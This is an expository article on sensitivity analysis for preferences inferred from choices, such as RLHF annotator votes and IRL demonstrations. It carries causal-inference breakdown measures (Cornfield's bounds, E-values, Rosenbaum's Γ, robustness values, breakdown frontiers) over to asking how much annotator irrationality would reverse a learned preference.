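# Sensitivity Analysis for Inferred Preferences: How Much Irrationality Would Overturn the Conclusion

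## Learned preferences and the assumption of near-rational behaviour

Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose or do. Economists infer tastes from purchases, roboticists infer goals from demonstrations, and developers of AI chatbots infer what users like from votes on pairs of answers. In each case the analyst observes only behaviour and has to assume something about how preferences produce it. Analysts usually assume that people choose what they prefer, with some noise. Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong such an assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

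Suppose a developer pays annotators to compare two answers to the same question. The annotators choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and the developer concludes that people prefer A. Suppose also that A is the longer answer and 40% of the annotators pick the longer answer without reading either. They supply 40 of A's 70 percentage points. The other 60% supply the remaining 30, so the annotators who read the answers split evenly. If half of the annotators choose by length, the same 70% result means that the readers chose B by 60 to 40, and the developer has the preference backwards. The 40% is a breakdown point, the smallest failure of the assumption of near-rational behaviour at which the conclusion no longer follows.

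### Running a model of choice backwards

To infer preferences, an analyst first needs a behavioural model, which predicts what the demonstrator (the person whose choices are the data) will choose, given their preferences. A reward function r represents these preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. For any candidate r, the behavioural model gives the probability of each choice the demonstrator could make. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to work back from choices to preferences, weighting each candidate in proportion to the probability it gave to the choices the demonstrator made.

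The workhorse is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option c from a set C, in its simplest form, as

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The parameter β sets how little noise there is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the demonstrator almost always picks the best option. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

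$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

so the log-odds of choosing A equal β[r(A) − r(B)]. With β fixed at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. The developer's 70% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the model therefore scores A 0.85 above B. Only the gap means anything, since adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction.

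*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls Bradley–Terry the predominant approach to learning from paired comparisons. It is also central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey RLHF for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the model until the differences between scores fit the annotators' votes as closely as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

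Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations instead of votes. A person drives a car or walks through a town, and the analyst infers a reward function from the sequence of actions. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the routes the person could have taken, so the same formula applies. But nobody shows the demonstrator the list of options, and the analyst can get that list wrong too. A common variant models each step separately. In a state s, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(β Q\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the total future reward expected after a if every later action is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name this model as one of the three most common in IRL. The other two are perfect optimality and causal entropy maximisation, in which the demonstrator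 trades reward against keeping actions as random as possible. In all three, people are optimal or noisily optimal.

Boltzmann rationality is a stronger assumption about people than it looks, because it adds noise only to the choice of action, after the person has calculated the values without error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann demonstrator would need to know the value of every action exactly, but it still rests some of its guarantees on this assumption.

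### Random noise and systematic bias

Noise of this kind rarely reverses a conclusion. If the true β is 0.1 and the analyst assumed 1, the gap between A and B is 8.5 rather than 0.85, but A is still preferred. Occasional slips have a similar effect. If each annotator has a firm favourite but picks the other answer by mistake with probability e, and a share p of them truly favour A, the expected share of votes for A is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Setting this to 0.7 with e = 0.2 gives p = 0.83, so the votes understate A's support. Slips could reverse the majority only if annotators were wrong more often than right.

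A slip rate of 20% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. Two independent sessions with a 20% slip rate would agree exactly that often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small and some annotators may have changed their minds, but the figure gives an idea of how much noise a preference dataset can contain while its majority choices are still correct.

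Systematic bias, by contrast, pushes many choices in the same direction. One well-studied example is hyperbolic discounting, a form of myopia in which a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this into a behavioural model and applied it to a simulated person who ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The person therefore chose donuts 67% of the time, close to the developer's 70%. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the part of the pattern that didn't fit as noise. The model that allowed for temptation on the way past the donut shop gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is weak support, and it depends on how much noise the analysts expected beforehand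 (the less noise, the stronger the case for the café). Still, the two models favoured opposite conclusions from the same choices.

False beliefs cause similar errors. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Default effects also cause errors, as when people keep an option because it was already ticked. So does the preference for length in the opening example, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as "verbosity bias" among the common errors in preference data.

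Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts such biases into the Bradley–Terry formula by adding a term:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value between A and B that the annotator would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the annotator gives this pair, and η is the combined pull towards A from everything else, such as its position on the screen or its format. The developer's votes fix only the total, 0.85. If η is larger than 0.85, Δ must be negative, and B is the better answer on reflection. An η of 0.85 would be enough to split the votes between two equally good answers 70 to 30. Low attention causes a separate problem, because a large difference that is hard to notice produces votes near 50–50, and Bradley–Terry then treats the two answers as nearly equal.

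Some evidence suggests that errors in real annotation lean one way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic, directional inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators also changes whose opinions remain, so some of that movement may reflect real disagreement rather than the removal of bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed β cannot represent distortions that depend on context. Analysts who vary only β test only the kind of irrationality that leaves the ranking intact.

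### What more data can and cannot fix

Sampling error is the difference between the votes the developer collected and the votes that an unlimited number of the same kind of annotators would give. It shrinks as the number of votes grows: a 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 61% to 79% with 100 votes, and from about 69% to 71% with 10,000. Both intervals exclude 50%, but neither shows whether the annotators vote by length. Collecting more votes does not change misspecification, which is the difference between the assumed behavioural model and how the demonstrator chooses.

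Liu and colleagues review a substantial literature on confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores. They say it is "largely open" how to keep such inferences valid when annotators differ and when earlier results determine which comparisons come next. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model is wrong, the fit converges with unlimited data to a projection, the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to the true choice probabilities. This measure of closeness gives the most weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often. Extra votes bring the estimate nearer to that projection, which may not be near the true probabilities.

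Extra observations can temporarily make inferred preferences less accurate. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. They fit a model that assumes Alice is optimal apart from random noise. By the sixth day of waiting, this model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper, since a rational person who cared would have started on day one. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns such a high probability to that conclusion. The first model recovers only when Alice finally does the work, and it then attributes the whole week of delay to noise.

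The developer can partly test the behavioural model against the votes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third answer, C, 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry adds the log-odds and predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Xing ran a similar check on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. No single set of scores could explain about 4.2% of the variation in log-odds (weighted by the number of votes), whereas chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average (p = 0.008). Bradley–Terry is therefore slightly wrong for these votes, but Xing notes that limited attention may not be the reason, since pooling different prompts and voters can have the same effect.

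This check does not detect a taste for length that adds a fixed bonus to every long answer, because all the sums remain consistent. Bradley–Terry fits such votes perfectly, and the scores it returns are quality plus bonus. Xing proves more generally that, for any reward values and any levels of attention, some set of η terms reproduces the observed votes exactly. "A is better" and "B is better, but annotators lean towards A" can therefore fit the votes equally well, and distinguishing between them requires some outside restriction on the bias.

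### The parallel with confounding

Epidemiologists face the same problem. Suppose a survey finds that heavy coffee drinkers have more heart attacks. If coffee drinkers also smoke more, and the survey didn't ask about smoking, coffee may look dangerous even if it is harmless. Smoking is then an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. To interpret the association as an effect of coffee, the epidemiologist has to assume that no such factor matters. A larger survey with the same questions cannot test that assumption, because it would not record the missing factor either.

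Epidemiologists can ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain away an association. Several measures estimate this, including the E-value, which Costa (2026) describes in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* as one of a family of such thresholds. Whether a confounder that strong is plausible remains a matter of judgement. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), for instance, policymakers set the permitted amount of hidden confounding from their prior beliefs.

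Inferring a preference from choices requires assuming that the demonstrator is near-rational, just as inferring an effect from an association requires assuming that there is no unmeasured confounder. In both cases the data leave the assumption at least partly untested, and a large enough failure of it would reverse the conclusion. It is therefore natural to ask how irrational the choices behind the developer's 70% would have to be to overturn the conclusion, as epidemiologists ask how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a finding about coffee.

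Preference data can also suffer from ordinary confounding, which is easy to confuse with irrationality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask a chatbot niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them that way. A developer who pools their votes with everyone else's may wrongly conclude that jargon appeals to users in general. Every annotator here could be perfectly rational. The hidden variable is who is asking, and causal tools apply to it with little change. Irrationality is a gap between what a person wants and what that same person picks, and it needs its own sensitivity parameter.

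### How far the transfer has got

Researchers have applied causal sensitivity analysis in reinforcement learning to assess how well a policy would perform, rather than to infer preferences. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a parameter Γ to limit how far a hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds that a past decision-maker took a given action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places such work in the tradition of causal sensitivity bounds.

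Economics offers a closer precedent. Analysts of consumer and business decisions often assume a particular distribution for the random part of utility because it makes the computation easy. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) presents a way to measure how much their predictions depend on that assumption. However, the assumption concerns the distribution of the random part of utility, which is a narrower issue than myopia or a bias towards the default option.

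The closest results in reward learning are theorems. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of the human has to be, and Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which departures from a behavioural model keep the error in the inferred reward below a chosen threshold. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) works with the set of all reward functions compatible with the feedback, an instance of partial identification. These results concern classes of models and rewards, so a developer with a spreadsheet of votes cannot use them directly to calculate how much length bias would put B ahead of A.

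As of December 2026, no published study of a learned reward appears to report how much irrationality would reverse a conclusion drawn from its dataset. Sensitivity analysis for inferred preferences is still largely a proposal, supported by related results.

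## How causal sensitivity analysis measures the threat from unmeasured confounding

In causal inference, this kind of question goes back to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. By the late 1950s, several studies had found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease. Assigning people to smoke would have been unethical, so all of the human evidence came from people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case cigarettes could be harmless. In response, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) calculated in *Smoking and lung cancer* how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the association. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this the first application of sensitivity analysis and arguably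 the most successful.

The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the risk ratio between the two groups is

$$RR = \frac{1 + p_1(g-1)}{1 + p_0(g-1)}$$

This ratio grows with g but never exceeds p₁/p₀. A factor that produces a ninefold difference in cancer must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since p₁ cannot exceed 100%, at most 11% of non-smokers could have it. The ratio never exceeds g either, so the factor must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Both conditions are minimums. If the factor raised the risk tenfold, 89% of smokers would need to have it even if no non-smoker did. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen,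 2009) gives a relative risk of about 60 for heavy smokers, which raises both minimums to about 60. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

Fisher was right that such a gene exists. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, the odds of lung cancer are about 1.7 times as high for those with two copies of the risk variant as for those with none. This effect is much too weak to explain a ninefold difference.

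Allowing for sampling error slightly reduces the amount of bias needed to overturn the finding. In a later study, Hammond matched 36,975 smokers to similar non-smokers and found a ratio of lung cancer deaths of 9.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.04 to 18.28. At the lower end of that interval, the factor would still have to be five times as common among smokers. Zhang and Small recommend that readers of any study take the end of the confidence interval nearest to "no effect" as the amount of bias that would undo the finding. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2023) calls this distance from "no effect" the G-value.

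A large threshold does not by itself make a conclusion reliable, as Zhang and Small show with vitamin C. In 1976 Cameron and Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C group lived about 160 days longer on average, and the confidence interval started at 100 days, so it would have taken a bias of about 100 days to undo the result. But the comparison had left out the stage of the disease, and a critic found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit. In another study, people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years before were more likely to be depressed than matched controls, and a bias of only 6 percentage points would have undone the result. Zhang and Small still find it fairly convincing, because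 the researchers included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible, and such crashes happen to people more or less at random.

### The E-value

Cornfield's calculation covers a single hidden factor that a person either has or lacks, and it assumes that smoking itself has no effect. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed these restrictions. They describe a confounder by two risk ratios. The first, RR_EU, is how many times more common some level of the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people (taking the level where the ratio is largest). The second, RR_UD, is the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome, within either group. A confounder with these two strengths can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most the bounding factor

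$$B = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}$$

For a factor that people either have or lack, this follows from Cornfield's equation. Substituting RR_UD for g and p₁/RR_EU for p₀ gives a ratio that is largest when p₁ = 1, meaning that every exposed person has the factor, and this maximum equals B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that no confounder or group of confounders can exceed this bound. As RR_UD grows without limit, B approaches RR_EU, which gives Cornfield's original condition.

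VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply the bound to a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as infants fed only breast milk (confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The investigators had adjusted for income, education and several other variables, but not for whether the mother smoked. If smoking raises the risk of death up to fourfold and is twice as common among mothers who use formula, then B = 4 × 2/(4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a risk ratio of about 2.4, so smoking of that strength could not account for the association.

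Explaining it away completely would require B to reach 3.9. Many pairs of strengths would do this. A factor five times as common among the formula-fed infants, for instance, would have to raise the risk of death about 14-fold. To get a single number, VanderWeele and Ding set the two strengths equal. Writing E for their common value,

$$\frac{E^2}{2E - 1} = RR \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E^2 - 2\,RR\,E + RR = 0$$

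and the quadratic formula gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

The larger root is the E-value, because the other root is below 1 and neither strength can be. For RR = 3.9 it is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) = 7.26. To explain away the association, a confounder would need a risk ratio of 7.26 with both formula feeding and respiratory death, beyond everything the study adjusted for. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger.

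The E-value for Hammond's ratio of 9.17 is 17.8, about twice Cornfield's figure. It is larger because it is calculated with the imbalance and the factor's effect on cancer set to the same size, while Cornfield's condition gives the smallest imbalance that could explain the ratio if that effect were unlimited.

The null here is a risk ratio of 1, which means no effect. To allow for sampling error, VanderWeele and Ding also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For the infant deaths that end is 1.8, which gives an E-value of 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0. So a confounder with risk ratios of 3.0 could shift the interval to include 1, though shifting the best estimate to 1 would require risk ratios of 7.26. If the interval already includes 1, its E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed to make it consistent with no effect. If the risk ratio is below 1, as it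 is for protective effects, the analyst inverts it before applying the formula.

An analyst can also choose a target other than the null. Ding and VanderWeele show that reducing an observed ratio of 2.5 to a true ratio of 1.5 takes confounding strengths of at least 2.72, compared with 4.44 to reduce it to 1. Sometimes the relevant target lies on the other side of the null. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) give an example in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer, but four years later a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene.

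E-values and p-values can rank the same findings differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare two reported benefits of breastfeeding. Its association with childhood leukaemia has a risk ratio of 0.80 (p < 0.001), and its association with ovarian cancer in the mother has an odds ratio of 0.5 (p = 0.006). The leukaemia result is less likely to be due to sampling error, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so a modest confounder could explain it.

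Whether a confounder of a given strength is plausible depends on the subject and on what the study has already measured. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, note that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because suicide has known risk factors with risk ratios of 5 or 10. An E-value of 2.5 is also more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, occupation and wealth than in one that recorded only whether people went to college. It is hard to imagine one missing variable producing a fivefold difference in mortality, but several together could, as between a young, rich, healthy person in a safe country and a poor, frail, old person in a country at war. A rare confounder usually causes much less bias than the bound allows, so it would have to be stronger than the E-value suggests to explain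 away the result.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), methods in Cornfield's tradition work best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. A second tradition limits only how strongly a hidden factor can affect who gets the treatment, and allows any relationship with the outcome. Its standard form is a model that Paul Rosenbaum published in 1987 for matched studies. Take two people with identical measured characteristics, and let π₁ and π₂ be their true probabilities of treatment. Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter Γ limits how far their odds can differ:

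$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)} \le \Gamma$$

At Γ = 1, two matched people are equally likely to get the treatment, as in a randomised experiment. At Γ = 2, a hidden factor could make one person's odds of treatment up to twice the other's.

Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, analyze Hammond's data on matched pairs of a smoker and a nonsmoker. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. They test Fisher's sharp null hypothesis, that smoking had no effect on any of these men. If it is true, the same men would have died whoever smoked, and chance determined only which man in each pair was the smoker. With no hidden bias, each man was equally likely to be the smoker, so we would expect the smoker to be the one who died in about 61 pairs, and a count of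 110 would be practically impossible.

If smoking had no effect on death, hidden bias could still raise the probability that the smoker in a pair with one smoker is the man who died, from 1/2 to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 5 this maximum is 5/6, so we would expect the smoker to be the one who died in up to 102 pairs, and the probability of 110 or more would be at most about 2%. At Γ = 6 the expected number rises to 105 and the probability to about 10%. Lin and colleagues found that the result stops being statistically significant at Γ = 5.6. Two men who looked alike on everything Hammond measured would therefore have to differ 5.6-fold in their odds of smoking before hidden bias and chance together could account for the deaths. If we ignored chance, the threshold would be 110/12 = 9.17, the ratio of smokers' deaths to nonsmokers' deaths in these pairs.

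This worst case assumes that the hidden factor matches the deaths perfectly, as well as affecting smoking. If it is a gene, all 122 men who died in these pairs carried it and none of their partners did. Real genetic associations are much weaker. Lin and colleagues cite a difference of about 30% in the odds of lung cancer between people with one copy of a risk variant and people with none. They therefore assumed that each man's probability of carrying the gene was between 10% and 90%, and looked for the worst case within those limits. The threshold rose from 5.6 to 14.5.

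The analyst therefore has to judge how much a hidden factor could change the odds of treatment and, in the newer version, how closely it could be related to the outcome. The 10% limit is a choice, and the result depends heavily on it. Rejecting the sharp null shows only that smoking affected someone, not how large the average effect was.

### Partial identification and the marginal sensitivity model

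In partial identification, the analyst chooses how much confounding to allow and finds every effect compatible with that amount and with the data. If the analyst allows none, the result is a single number. Allowing more turns that number into an interval, which widens until it includes zero. More data make the ends of the interval more certain but do not close the gap between them.

The usual tool is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006 and Zhao and colleagues developed into a practical method. It compares a person's true odds of treatment with the odds an analyst would predict from measured characteristics, and requires the ratio to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. Rosenbaum's Γ compares two people with each other, so the two scales differ somewhat. Zhao and colleagues show that any confounding allowed under Λ = 2 is also allowed under Γ = 4, and that any confounding allowed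 under Γ = 4 and consistent with the observed data is also allowed under Λ = 4.

The interval comes from inverse probability weighting. To estimate the average outcome if everyone had the treatment, the analyst gives each treated person a weight of one divided by their probability of treatment. A treated person with a 50% chance gets a weight of 2, so they also represent one similar untreated person. If Λ = 2, that person's true probability could be from 33% to 67%, and their weight from 3 to 1.5. To find the highest possible average, the analyst gives large weights to treated people with good outcomes and small weights to those with bad outcomes. Reversing the weights gives the lowest. The analyst then does the same for the untreated people and subtracts to get a range for the effect.

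Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, give an exact formula for the case in which outcomes follow a bell curve around their predicted values. If the estimated effect is ψ and the outcomes vary around the predictions with standard deviation σ, the interval is

$$\psi \;\pm\; \frac{\Lambda^2 - 1}{\Lambda}\;\phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+1}\right)\right)\sigma$$

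where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For an estimated effect of 0.5 and σ = 1, it gives:

| Λ | True probability of treatment for someone with a predicted 50% | Range for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | −0.35 to 1.35 |

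The interval reaches zero when Λ is about 1.9. Below that value, the data and the assumption together imply that the treatment helps on average. The null is an average effect of zero, which is weaker than Rosenbaum's because it would also hold if the treatment helped some people and harmed others equally. The formula shows that a finding is more robust when the effect is larger or when the measured variables predict the outcome well, since good predictors leave less variation for a hidden factor to explain. If better measurements halved σ, the interval would not reach zero until Λ was about 3.7. The analyst still has to decide whether a hidden factor could plausibly change the odds by that much.

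If the interval from this method is wider than it has to be, it reaches zero at too small a Λ, so the breakdown value is too low and the finding looks more fragile than it is. An interval is sharp if it contains every effect compatible with the data and the assumption, and no others. Dorn and Guo showed that the method of Zhao and colleagues generally does not give sharp intervals. It allows the true probability of treatment to be, for example, one third for everyone below the average age and two thirds for everyone above it, even when the data show that half of each group got the treatment. Dorn and Guo's method excludes such cases. In a simple example with Λ = 2, the sharp interval for the average outcome under treatment is ±0.27. The older method gives at least ±0.86 if the measured variable has a standard deviation of 3, and the gap between the two intervals grows with that standard deviation.

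The tighter bounds are less reliable in small samples. In simulations with 500 observations, confidence intervals from one version of the new method covered the true range about 85% of the time, rather than the intended 90%. The older intervals were so wide that they covered it every time.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends sharp bounds to rules that assign treatments to patients according to their characteristics. The method computes a sharp bound on how badly a rule could perform under a given amount of confounding, for any finite number of treatments, and then selects the rule whose worst case is best. A loose bound would do more harm here than in a published interval, because it could lead a hospital to reject a good rule out of excessive caution. The analyst must still supply the limit on confounding, from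 knowledge of the subject or from a rule of thumb.

### The robustness value

Many social scientists estimate effects with linear regression and rarely think in risk ratios or odds. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, express the strength of a confounder as shares of explained variance instead. Suppose a regression leaves out a variable Z. Let R²_D be the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that Z explains once the regression has accounted for the measured variables. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that Z explains once it has accounted for the treatment as well. The bias, relative to the size of the estimate, is

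$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{|\text{estimate}|} = \frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y \, R^2_D}{1 - R^2_D}}, \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

where t is the estimate's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. As with the E-value, Cinelli and Hazlett set the two strengths equal and ask when the bias is as large as the estimate. If both shares equal RV, then RV²/(1 − RV) = f², and solving for RV gives

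$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

Their main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. Those who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. The t-statistic was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f = 0.149 and RV = 13.9%. An omitted variable that explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes could bring the estimated effect to zero, and one that explained less of both could not. An omitted variable that explained 7.6% of both could make the effect lose statistical significance at the 5% level.

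The null is a regression coefficient of zero, although the analyst can instead ask how strong a confounder would have to be to halve the estimate. A confounder whose association with either the treatment or the outcome is below the robustness value can still overturn the result if its other association is strong enough. In the Darfur case, a variable that explained all of the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in injury. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that such a variable is unlikely, because the attackers' violence was largely indiscriminate within villages. That argument depends on knowledge of the conflict that the regression cannot provide. Analysts often support such arguments by benchmarking the hypothetical confounder against a measured variable, such as the respondent's sex.

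The robustness value also depends on the linear model being correct. Ding and colleagues class it as a parametric method, and say that such methods in principle need a second sensitivity analysis to check the assumptions behind the first. They add that Chernozhukov and colleagues have since extended it to models that do not assume a linear form for the outcome.

### Breakdown points and breakdown frontiers

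The thresholds above are all breakdown points, each for a different measure of confounding. The same idea applies to any assumption that can fail by degrees. Horowitz and Manski introduced it to partial identification in 1995, in work on surveys and other data in which an unknown share of the records is wrong.

Suppose that 70% of people in a survey report having had a vaccine, and an official concludes that a majority have. If a share λ of the records could be wrong in any way, the true figure could be as low as 70% − λ. The majority then disappears at λ = 20%, the breakdown point, if every wrong record belongs to an unvaccinated person and says "yes". If errors are instead unrelated to whether the person has had the vaccine, the correct records are representative of everyone, like the annotators who read both answers, and the breakdown point doubles to 40%. The official therefore has to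 judge both how common errors are and which kind they are. The method isn't tied to a fixed null, so it works equally well for "at least 60%" or any other conclusion.

A single breakdown point can mislead when several assumptions might fail together. Suppose that 40% of the people in the official's sample never answered, and that the vaccination rate among them is lower than among those who did by some amount d. If a share λ of the answers is also wrong in the most damaging way, the true rate in the whole sample is

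$$0.7 - \lambda - 0.4\,d$$

Each assumption looks fairly safe if the other holds, since the majority survives until 20% of answers are wrong, or until non-respondents have a vaccination rate 50 percentage points lower. When both assumptions fail, smaller violations are enough. The majority disappears when 10% of answers are wrong and non-respondents are 25 points lower. The line λ + 0.4d = 0.2 is a breakdown frontier, which separates the combinations of λ and d that still imply a majority from those that do not.

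Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, developed the idea for treatment effects. They relax two assumptions. The first is random assignment, which they relax by letting the probability of treatment depend, up to a limit, on how a person would fare with or without it. The second is rank invariance, which means that people would have the same earnings rank with the treatment as without it. They let this assumption fail for a given share of the population. Estimating the share of people who benefit requires some such assumption, even in a perfect experiment, because nobody is ever observed both with and without the treatment. Masten and Poirier also provide confidence bands, since an analyst has to estimate the frontier from a sample.

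They applied the method to the effect of having been a child soldier on later wages. Sufficiently weak conclusions held up when both assumptions failed to some degree. Some stronger conclusions held up under large failures of rank invariance but not necessarily of random assignment, so better evidence about random assignment would help most. A frontier replaces one number with a curve, so readers have to decide which combinations of failures are plausible and check whether the curve lies beyond them. It also covers only the assumptions the analyst chose to relax, so neither λ nor d would reveal that the survey of vaccinations had reached the wrong population.

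## Translating the measures from confounding to irrationality

A causal sensitivity analysis needs an effect, a null value, a hidden factor that could produce the same data without the effect, and a numerical limit on that factor's strength. Preference inference has a counterpart for each.

| Causal inference | Preference inference | The developer's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an exposure | Difference in reward | A scores 0.85 above B |
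| Null value (no effect) | Indifference, or a change in the best action | A and B score the same, or another answer overtakes A |
| Unmeasured confounder | Systematic bias in the demonstrator | Annotators lean towards the longer answer |
| Sensitivity parameter | Size or frequency of the bias | How strongly, or how often, length decides the vote |

The thresholds worked out here are illustrations, which apply the causal algebra to the developer's 70% vote for answer A over answer B.

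### Four thresholds for the same 70%

The simplest bias to model acts on every vote. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds an annotator's bias to the Bradley–Terry log-odds as a separate term, like the η in Xing's formula. A bias of 0.85 would account for the developer's whole result. It multiplies the odds of choosing A by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Rosenbaum's limit for matched pairs, Γ/(1 + Γ), also equals 0.7 when Γ = 2.33.

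Alternatively, some annotators may vote for A whatever they want, like the 40% who chose by length in the opening example. Discarding a share q of all votes, every one of them cast for A, leaves A with a share of

$$\frac{0.7 - q}{1 - q}$$

which falls to one half at q = 0.4.

Reversing votes has twice the effect of discarding them, because each reversal takes a vote from A and gives it to B. Reversing 20% of all votes is therefore enough to remove the majority, as in the vaccination survey. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) measures corruption in a similar way, using a hypothetical attacker who inspects the data and then alters up to a share ε of the records, including the votes. The developer's majority is safe from such an attacker only while ε is below 20%.

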